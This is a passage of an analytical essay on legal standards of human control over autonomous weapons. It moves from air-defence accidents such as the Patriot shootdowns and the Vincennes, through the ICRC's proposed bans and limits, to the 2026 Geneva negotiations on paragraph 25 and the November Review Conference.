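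The cases in which nobody chose to fire killed two people in total, while the *Vincennes* alone killed 290. An airliner carries far more people than a military jet, so the totals do not show that machines are safer, but they count against any standard that only requires a person to approve the shot. Bode and Watts would answer that stress, haste and too much data had made some of these approvals nearly worthless, and Hawley's experience supports them. Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defences fire. Hawley found that the Army could meet this requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

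### What the accidents leave unmeasured

Bode and Watts chose some of their cases because they were famous disasters. Such cases can show how control fails, but not how often, because they exclude the encounters in which crews correctly left an airliner alone, which nobody reports.

The Patriot's record in 2003 gives the only error rate per engagement. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, which the Army considered unacceptable. With so few engagements, the figure is very uncertain. If each engagement had the same independent chance of being a mistake, the standard 95 per cent interval for that chance would run from about 2 to 52 per cent.

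The error rate also depends on what one counts. If, for illustration, friendly aircraft flew within reach of the batteries 10,000 times, two wrong shots would be one in 5,000 passes. That rate is useful to a pilot who has to fly past the system, while the share of firings that were wrong is useful to someone deciding whether to trust the system when it fires. Neither rate can be compared with manual fire, because no one has published figures for crews that identified targets themselves in the same airspace.

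A list of wrongful shots leaves out the deaths that result when a weapon should have fired but didn't. In May 1987 the captain of the USS *Stark* watched an Iraqi jet for an hour and decided not to engage it. The jet hit his ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The US Navy then gave captains more freedom to shoot, which is part of the background to the *Vincennes*. In 1991 a Patriot at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed because of a software problem, according to a US General Accounting Office report cited by Ding (2024). An Iraqi Scud got through and killed 28 American soldiers.

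The cases are also much stronger evidence against longer-range missile systems than against close-in guns. All five shootdowns that Bode and Watts discuss involved these missile systems, which search for targets in airspace that other aircraft use. The three Phalanx accidents killed one person in total, but nobody can turn that into a rate either without knowing how many hours crews have spent in automatic mode.

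### From air defences to loitering munitions

Bode and Watts extended their argument to loitering munitions, which look for targets over enemy ground. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) again compiles a catalogue. According to the University of Southern Denmark, where Bode works, the study asked whether the development and use of these munitions since the 1980s had affected emerging norms of human control. It concluded that they had, for the worse. In a post on the ICRC's blog, Bode and Watts (2023) wrote that loitering munitions set "problematic precedents" for human control, citing their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine, and called for binding rules.

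This weapon is a poor example for critics who rely on acceptance, because several governments had cancelled similar projects and loitering munitions have spread much more recently than ship-defence guns. The wide use of loitering munitions in a few recent wars shows that armies find them useful, but not that operators understand what the munitions will hit.

### The case for current practice

In response to the accidents, defenders of automatic air defence say that crews use the systems against missiles and aircraft in areas they have cleared, that the systems save lives, and that the military has corrected the faults.

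Even organisations that want new restrictions accept much of the first reply. *Increasing complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives three reasons why older defensive systems are easier to control. The user knows roughly where the weapon will apply force, is on the spot and can switch it off, and can understand its simple target profile, such as a projectile in the sky. The gun on a warship in open water fits this description. But the *Vincennes* was near a busy airport, and the Patriots in 2003 had many friendly aircraft overhead. Bode and Watts conclude that limits on where and when a system operates can fail, and that the operator's ability to question the machine matters most. One could equally conclude that the limits in these cases were missing or badly set.

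The second reply has strong support. Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system* reports that the Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected in 2003. The Defense Science Board called its performance a "substantial success", according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that no crew could conduct such an engagement by hand. The scale of use also matters. *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons* refers to tens of thousands of surface-to-air weapons with autonomous control systems. But protecting soldiers from Scuds requires automatic mode only against ballistic missiles, not against everything else on the radar screen.

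The record on the third reply is mixed. After the *Vincennes* disaster, the US Navy spent seven years researching human error and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays. After 2003, the Army lengthened Patriot training slightly and required crews to get permission from the Air Force before engaging. Hawley judged that this rule "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for crews to ask permission. Training tests at his laboratory led to no significant change. The Army had known about the identification problem since near misses in the 1991 war, and 12 years later it was still waiting for a technical fix.

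### How much of the third premise survives

The Patriot's history contradicts the idea that its acceptance meant governments had examined the human control over it and found it adequate. The Army's confidence rested partly on inflated success rates, and it persisted despite warnings from the Army's own specialist and known faults in identification. Outsiders knew too little to object because the rules for crews were secret. Long use under these conditions proves little about control. A standard is not mistaken merely because the Patriot's automatic mode fails it, since that mode would also have failed the Army's own 1984 guidance.

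Governments may also accept a weapon knowing that human control over it is limited, because they consider the alternative worse. The accidents do not show that this judgment is wrong. A crew that has six seconds to stop a missile cannot meet the conditions Bode and Watts set for meaningful control. They require operators to understand how the system picks targets, understand the situation and be able to question the machine's choice. A rule that enforced those conditions for every shot would leave the ship open to attack. Supporters of the rule would have to explain why the sailors should bear that risk, and the history of the Patriot does not provide a reason.

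The critics can therefore still argue, more narrowly, that a standard forbidding particular uses, such as automatic fire at incoming missiles over open sea, would cause more deaths than it prevented. This is close to Crootof's argument from harm, and it requires evidence for each use. Paul Scharre, whose remark about the catapult made accepted weapons the test of a standard, wrote the preface to Hawley's study. He attributed the 2003 shootdowns to "a complex mix of human and machine failures" and called their lessons vital for understanding the role of people in such weapons. That is hard to reconcile with the view that any sound standard must permit every long-used weapon.

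## The Red Cross proposals and the Geneva text, 2021 to 2026

If long use does not prove that people control a weapon well enough, each accepted weapon needs its own assessment. The ICRC has proposed rules that work this way. It counts mines, close-in guns and some loitering munitions as autonomous weapons, and would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The American, British and Chinese definitions protected existing weapons mainly by leaving them out or exempting them. The ICRC does not need to do this, because its proposals allow some autonomous weapons under restrictions.

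In May 2021 the ICRC called for binding rules in its statement *International Committee of the Red Cross position on autonomous weapon systems* (2020), which appeared in a journal issue dated the previous year. It gave a fuller legal argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025), which it published in October and reissued with a summary in December.

### A wide definition

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has activated or launched it, selects a target and applies force to it without further human intervention. A sensor reading that matches a general target profile triggers the weapon. The technology can be crude and need not include artificial intelligence. The ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. It also lists sensor-fused munitions, certain loitering munitions, close-in guns and tank protection systems, at least in modes where they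 fire by themselves.

The definition excludes weapons that are autonomous only in other respects, such as navigation or "locking on" to targets that somebody has already defined. A missile that a pilot fixes on one aircraft before launch is therefore not an autonomous weapon. The ICRC draws the line here because the user of an autonomous weapon does not know which specific target it will strike. The definition also excludes software that recommends targets for people to approve, although Wood argues that such software can take over a person's judgement more completely than an autonomous weapon does.

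According to the ICRC, armies typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always under a supervisor who can intervene. It names mines as the exception. The ICRC wants to turn these practical limits into law. Horowitz and Scharre also started from present practice, but they derived a general standard of informed decisions from it.

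### Judging every strike at activation

The ICRC holds that an attack begins when a weapon is activated. In support, it cites the 1996 mine protocol, which already applies several rules on attacks to the laying of a mine. On this view, a commander has to judge every possible strike before activating the weapon.

The longer a weapon searches and the more sites it covers, the more its commander has to assess. Suppose a loitering munition will search for two hours and could find a radar at any of 20 sites. A site beside a road may be empty at dawn and crowded when a market opens, so the commander has to consider time as well as place. If she considers each site in ten-minute steps, she has 240 combinations to assess. If she cuts the search to ten minutes and five sites, she has five.

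In the ICRC's view, built-in safeguards such as a self-deactivation timer or a sensor-based fuse do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions.

### Two bans

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. It expects the ban to cover weapons whose learning changes their behaviour after activation, and probably some swarms, whose joint behaviour engineers can only estimate as probabilities. It compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". A simple weapon can also fall under the ban if its user does not know what else is in the area. For example, it would be unlawful to activate a weapon that attacks a type of troop carrier if the user could expect civilian vehicles to set it off.

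The other ban covers autonomous weapons that target people directly. Whether a person is a lawful target depends on details that a general target profile is unlikely to include. A civilian who steals weapons from a base may be a lawful target if he is helping the enemy, but not if he means to sell them. To a sensor, a soldier raising his hands to surrender can look like one raising a rifle. Governments disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or only a wish to talk. The ICRC adds that a swarm unable to recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers might leave no survivors, which could violate the rule against denying quarter.

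The ICRC also relies on precedent. States have banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and lasers designed to blind people but not lasers for use against equipment. According to the ICRC, the blinding laser ban worked especially well because states agreed on it before anyone had used the weapons in battle.

Limits on time and area could not by themselves exclude the sentry gun in a fenced strip, or the hunting weapon whose software its makers had frozen and refined until it seldom made mistakes. The ban on targeting people excludes both, but the legal argument for the ban depends partly on what sensors can do. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of violations. A machine that recognised surrender more reliably than frightened soldiers do would weaken that argument. The ICRC's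 ethical objection would still stand, but the legal paper does not cover ethics.

### Limits on everything else

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes a combination of limits:

- **Targets:** only military objectives by nature.
- **Time and area:** a limited duration and a limited geographical scope.
- **Scale:** a limited number of engagements.
- **Situation:** only places without civilians or civilian objects.
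- **Supervision:** as far as feasible, a person who can monitor the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. Where this is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

The limit on targets is meant to ensure that the commander's judgement still holds when the weapon strikes. A tank remains a military objective, but a hotel full of soldiers stops being one when the soldiers leave.

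The limit on situations is the hardest to reconcile with accepted weapons. The ICRC counts tank protection systems as autonomous weapons, so a strict reading would forbid a crew to leave one on in an inhabited town, even though the crew might die without it. Automatic missile defences for cities also operate where civilians are present, because they exist to protect them. A drafter could solve part of the problem by defining "situation" as the airspace where the interception happens, but debris would still fall on the streets below.

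These limits would also have done little to prevent the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003. No civilian was in either aircraft, and the system had classified both as enemy missiles, which are military objectives by nature. The limits protect civilians, so an army still needs separate measures to protect its own pilots.

### The seven test weapons under the ICRC's rules

| Test weapon | Autonomous under the definition? | Result under the ICRC's proposals |
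|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Yes | Ban, because it targets people |
| Self-destructing anti-vehicle mine | Yes | Disputed |
| Missile, lock-on before launch | No | No new rule |
| Missile, lock-on after launch | Depends on what the crew has defined | No new rule, or the limits above |
| Close-in gun in automatic mode | Yes | Acceptable over open sea, with a supervisor |
| Loitering anti-radar munition | Yes | Acceptable only for a short search of a small area without civilians |
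| Learning weapon that hunts people | Yes | Ban, on both grounds |

The ICRC's approach handles the close-in gun better than any strict control standard. It allows the gun to fire without a person approving each shot, as long as the targets are missiles, civilian ships and aircraft are away from the area, and a supervisor can stop the gun. The table is based on use in the open sea because the same gun in automatic mode near a busy airport would break the limit on situations.

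The anti-vehicle mine is harder to classify. Its timer limits how long it lasts, but its target profile, a vehicle's weight, is not limited to military objectives by nature, because a bus also fits it. An army could reply that a guarded fence keeps buses out. If drafters read the limit on targets as a limit on the profile, the fence would not help, and the proposals would rule out a lawful and widely held weapon, as the critics predict in their second premise. The ICRC says that any new limits would add to existing weapons treaties rather than replace them, so the mine protocol would not automatically exempt these mines.

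A crew firing a missile that locks on after launch has defined its target if it is tracking one destroyer, but not if it is firing into a stretch of sea where some warship may be. Diplomats in Geneva argued in 2026 over the cases in between.

### From deadlock to a draft

In December 2021 the CCW's members held a review conference but failed to open negotiations on new rules. Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel. The CCW works by consensus, so a handful of states could block what a majority wanted. The conference allowed the GGE only ten days of meetings in 2022 to consider proposals. An American proposal to spend two years on a voluntary code of conduct won little support.

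Two years later the members asked the GGE to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which let the group draft rules before the members had settled whether they should be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a working draft known as the rolling text in 2024 and revised it as talks went on. The group had 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

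The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can still fit this description if an operator sets the parameters of the target and does nothing else. In 2013 the British minister Alistair Burt had cited the setting of parameters as evidence that people were involved.

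The December draft adds "identify" to the two verbs in the ICRC's definition, "select" and "engage". The addition may matter for mines, since a government could argue that a pressure plate identifies nothing. The word "and" may matter too, because a weapon that performs only two of the three tasks would not fit the definition. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) traces how states disagreed over wide and narrow readings of "identification" and "selection". Sari, a legal scholar, argues that neither task is ever fully automated, because people narrow down the possible targets before the machine does. He thinks a definition should depend less on how the verbs are joined than on how operator and system divide the tasks.

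The draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states "should" ensure through measures that include:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations
- limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
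- a bar on significant changes to the mission without human intervention, including changes through learning in real time
- timely deactivation, self-destruction or a similar mechanism
- a defined perimeter, with use restricted to "military objects".

Most of the ICRC's limits therefore appear in some form, though "should" makes them recommendations. The ban on weapons that target people is missing.

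The group had only provisionally agreed on these words. Laura Varella, who follows the talks for a disarmament programme, reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that in March 2026 the United States proposed replacing human control with "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella, 2026). Many delegations objected that this was too weak to protect civilians. During the week of talks, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from more than 40 to more than 70. Varella also quotes a Belgian warning against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

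The chair circulated a revised rolling text in June, turned it into a draft report in July and proposed further changes in August. The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. It adopted the report by consensus during the night of 4 September, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026).

### Paragraph 25

Paragraph 25 of the report describes the weapons that the other paragraphs cover. It has an opening sentence, which diplomats call the chapeau, and three subparagraphs. Much of the dispute was over subparagraph (a). Under its first sentence, a weapon can still fit the description when a person determines "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". Under its second, a weapon does not fit when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target, or the "specific group of targets", that it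 will engage.

A few hours before the report's adoption, the chair read the group's understanding of this paragraph into the record. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, which is not an official record, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, and that the description does not depend on a system's intended purpose or primary function. He added that the group had considered wording about purpose and function and had not adopted it.

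India had proposed "designed to" instead of "can". Ireland objected that this would open a loophole, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A manufacturer could say, for instance, that it had designed a drone for reconnaissance, or a gun to await an operator's approval, and had added an autonomous mode as a back-up. A test based on what a weapon can do covers both machines, much as Crootof considers the Phalanx an autonomous weapon even while its crew keeps it in manual mode.

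The second sentence of subparagraph (a), by contrast, depends on what people do in a particular attack. An operator who chooses one incoming missile and presses the button has determined the specific target, even though the gun could have fired by itself. Together, the two sentences seem to cover every weapon that can choose its own targets, except when people have already chosen the targets.

Delegates also disagreed over the word "lethal", which is in the group's title. South Korea wanted the opening sentence to mention lethal force. Panama asked what would happen if an autonomous weapon severed a civilian's limb without killing him. The chair added the words in a redraft, and relied on subparagraph (b) to make clear that a lethal weapon still counts when somebody uses it only to injure people or damage objects.

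### Missiles that lock on after launch

The chair also said that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a category or class, and the weapon determines which objects in it to engage, the weapon stays within the description.

The result for an anti-ship missile that locks on after launch depends on what its crew has determined:

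| What the crew has determined | Does paragraph 25 cover the missile? |
|---|---|
| One destroyer that it is tracking | No |
| A flotilla it has identified, within which the missile picks a ship | No |
| Any warship in a given stretch of sea | Yes |

The Pentagon's 2023 definition of a specific target group divides these cases the same way, but the understanding that the chair read out lacks the American directive's condition on launch procedures. Without that condition, a crew could choose one destroyer as its target, fire from far away on an old report and hit a freighter, using a missile that paragraph 25 does not cover.

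Ireland made a related objection to the second sentence, arguing that the operator's earlier assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. Brazil proposed that people should also have to determine the moment and circumstances of the attack. Germany thought this might address the concern that the description would be too narrow if it left out fire-and-forget weapons.

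The chair took up part of Brazil's idea and added "and the moment of engagement" to his redraft. He explained that the phrase was meant for systems that lie dormant for a long time after people have set their targets. The crew of a fast missile could still claim to have determined the moment of engagement to within a few minutes, but someone who laid a CAPTOR mine for a known submarine could not.

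Bangladesh, Panama, Colombia and the ICRC preferred "a group of specific targets" to "a specific group of targets". Bangladesh argued that its wording would mean a person had determined each target in the group. The chair replied that this would make the word "group" superfluous, since the text could then refer to "specific targets". Mexico proposed that shorter wording. The chair's final explanation kept "specific group of targets", so a missile may choose among the ships of an identified flotilla without coming under paragraph 25.

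Like the Pentagon's definition, the phrase might exempt a weapon that searches a city for the members of one militia unit. The chair gave a formation as an example, which suggests he meant something people can locate and track, and this would exclude fighters scattered among civilians. But the recorded explanation does not limit groups to objects.

A weapon outside paragraph 25 remains subject to IHL, but the report's measures on human control and testing do not apply to it as an autonomous weapon. New Zealand asked for a narrow reading of the exception so that nobody would treat such weapons as exempt from otherwise relevant safeguards.

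Falling under paragraph 25 does not make a weapon unlawful. A Harpy searching for any radar of a certain type is covered because its user has named only a class of target. IHL prohibits attacks that are not directed at a "specific military objective", so whether this use is lawful depends partly on whether a class can be one. Lawyers disagree about this, according to SIPRI (2023).

### Missile defence, mines and Turkey's reservation

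Czechia warned against a description that automatically covered defences operating under strict time limits, such as missile defences and tank protection systems. It wanted to distinguish people who set criteria beforehand from people who determine a specific target or group. The adopted approach includes this distinction, but it does not exclude a gun in automatic mode, because the crew has set criteria for a class, fast objects on a collision course, and the computer determines which object to shoot. The gun's defensive purpose does not exclude it either, because the group had rejected a test of purpose.

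A crew might still fall outside the description by waiting. If officers switch on the gun to deal with four missiles they have seen approaching, they have arguably identified a formation, which they would not have done if they had switched it on an hour earlier. The gun does the same thing in both cases. The crew that waits knows more about the targets, but is involved for only a few seconds longer.

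None of the sixteen delegations that spoke between Germany's statement and the chair's redraft mentioned mines, although they discussed fire-and-forget weapons and missile defence. This may be because the CCW already has a protocol on land mines. But neither that protocol nor the Hague rules of 1907 cover mines that release a torpedo, such as the CAPTOR. A CAPTOR also comes much closer than a pressure-plate mine to identifying, selecting and engaging a target.

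The December draft had mentioned the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" in future. Subparagraph (c) keeps the description open to later understandings, so governments can return to the question of exemptions.

At the last formal meeting before adoption, Turkey said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations. It said that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It understood "must" in the text to reflect duties that each state already had. Those duties differ because some states, including Turkey, have not joined the 1977 treaty containing the main rules on attacks. Turkey also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument. No other delegation spoke about the chair's reading at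 that meeting.

### What the drafters removed

By July 2026 the draft report no longer restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to restore the limit, giving the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is back in civilian use before the weapon strikes. The ICRC cited the December draft as an earlier version that contained the limit, but that draft used the looser phrase "military objects", which could cover the bus while it carries soldiers. A limit to objectives by nature would always exclude the bus.

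The ICRC also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording follows the Ottawa Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine, so the ban would treat an autonomous weapon that targets people as a kind of anti-personnel mine. A crewed tank would remain a permissible target, because the weapon's target profile represents the tank rather than its crew. The ICRC nevertheless called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty, and urged states to keep its prohibitions, control measures and testing requirements.

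The report the group adopted was weaker than some states had hoped. A week later the chair presented it to a preparatory meeting for the next review conference. His summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, covers the description of the weapons, the application of IHL, control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. It mentions neither a ban on targeting people nor a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature. Austria regretted that "important paragraphs" had been deleted and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise control.

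### Does "context-appropriate" control answer the objection?

The Geneva approach deals well with the complaint that strict standards condemn accepted weapons. A ship's gun can be an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25 and still satisfy the December measures, even though no person approves each shot, because its crew limits when it is on, what it fires at and how long it stays active. An anti-vehicle mine with a reliable timer on a guarded road could also satisfy them if the army restricts the mine's effects to military vehicles.

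Keeping out dangerous new weapons is harder. The learning weapon as first described fails. But a commander could send the version with frozen software into one square kilometre of a city for an hour, limit it to five engagements and keep the ability to switch it off remotely. Every type of limit on the December list would then be in place. The text would allow her to use the weapon if she could "adequately" anticipate its effects and if that much judgement were "context-appropriate" in a city. One government could decide that neither condition was met and another that both were.

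Two ICRC proposals missing from the Geneva text would have settled this case. A ban on targeting people would prohibit the weapon whatever its error rate, and a limit to objects that are military objectives by nature would prohibit machines that attack buses or hotels. Compliance with both can be checked largely from a weapon's target profile. Without them, most of the earlier disagreement over "meaningful" continues over "context-appropriate" and "adequately".

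The text can limit what armies do even though it relies on undefined terms. The law of proportionality also depends on an undefined word, "excessive", and armies train their officers to apply it. Unlike a bare demand for human control, the measures give a legal adviser specific questions to ask about time, area and the number of strikes. Fixed numbers like those in the 1996 mine protocol would be harder to agree on for the area or duration of a search, because ten minutes may be too long over a market and two hours may be harmless over a desert. It is therefore sensible to tie control to context, but this leaves the army using the weapon to judge the context.

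### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on Saturday, 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and it failed for lack of consensus.

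The members instead gave the group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as its Swiss president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He expected the work to clarify which weapons IHL allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. The ICRC proposed the same division between banned and restricted weapons in 2021.

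Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to A News. The Secretary-General had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. It repeated its demand for bans on unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots described the mandate as "watered-down".

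The new mandate still requires consensus, so the states that opposed binding rules in November can block a recommendation for them in 2028. Governments that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. It could include the ICRC's bans and limits, but the countries most likely to build and sell the weapons could decline to join.
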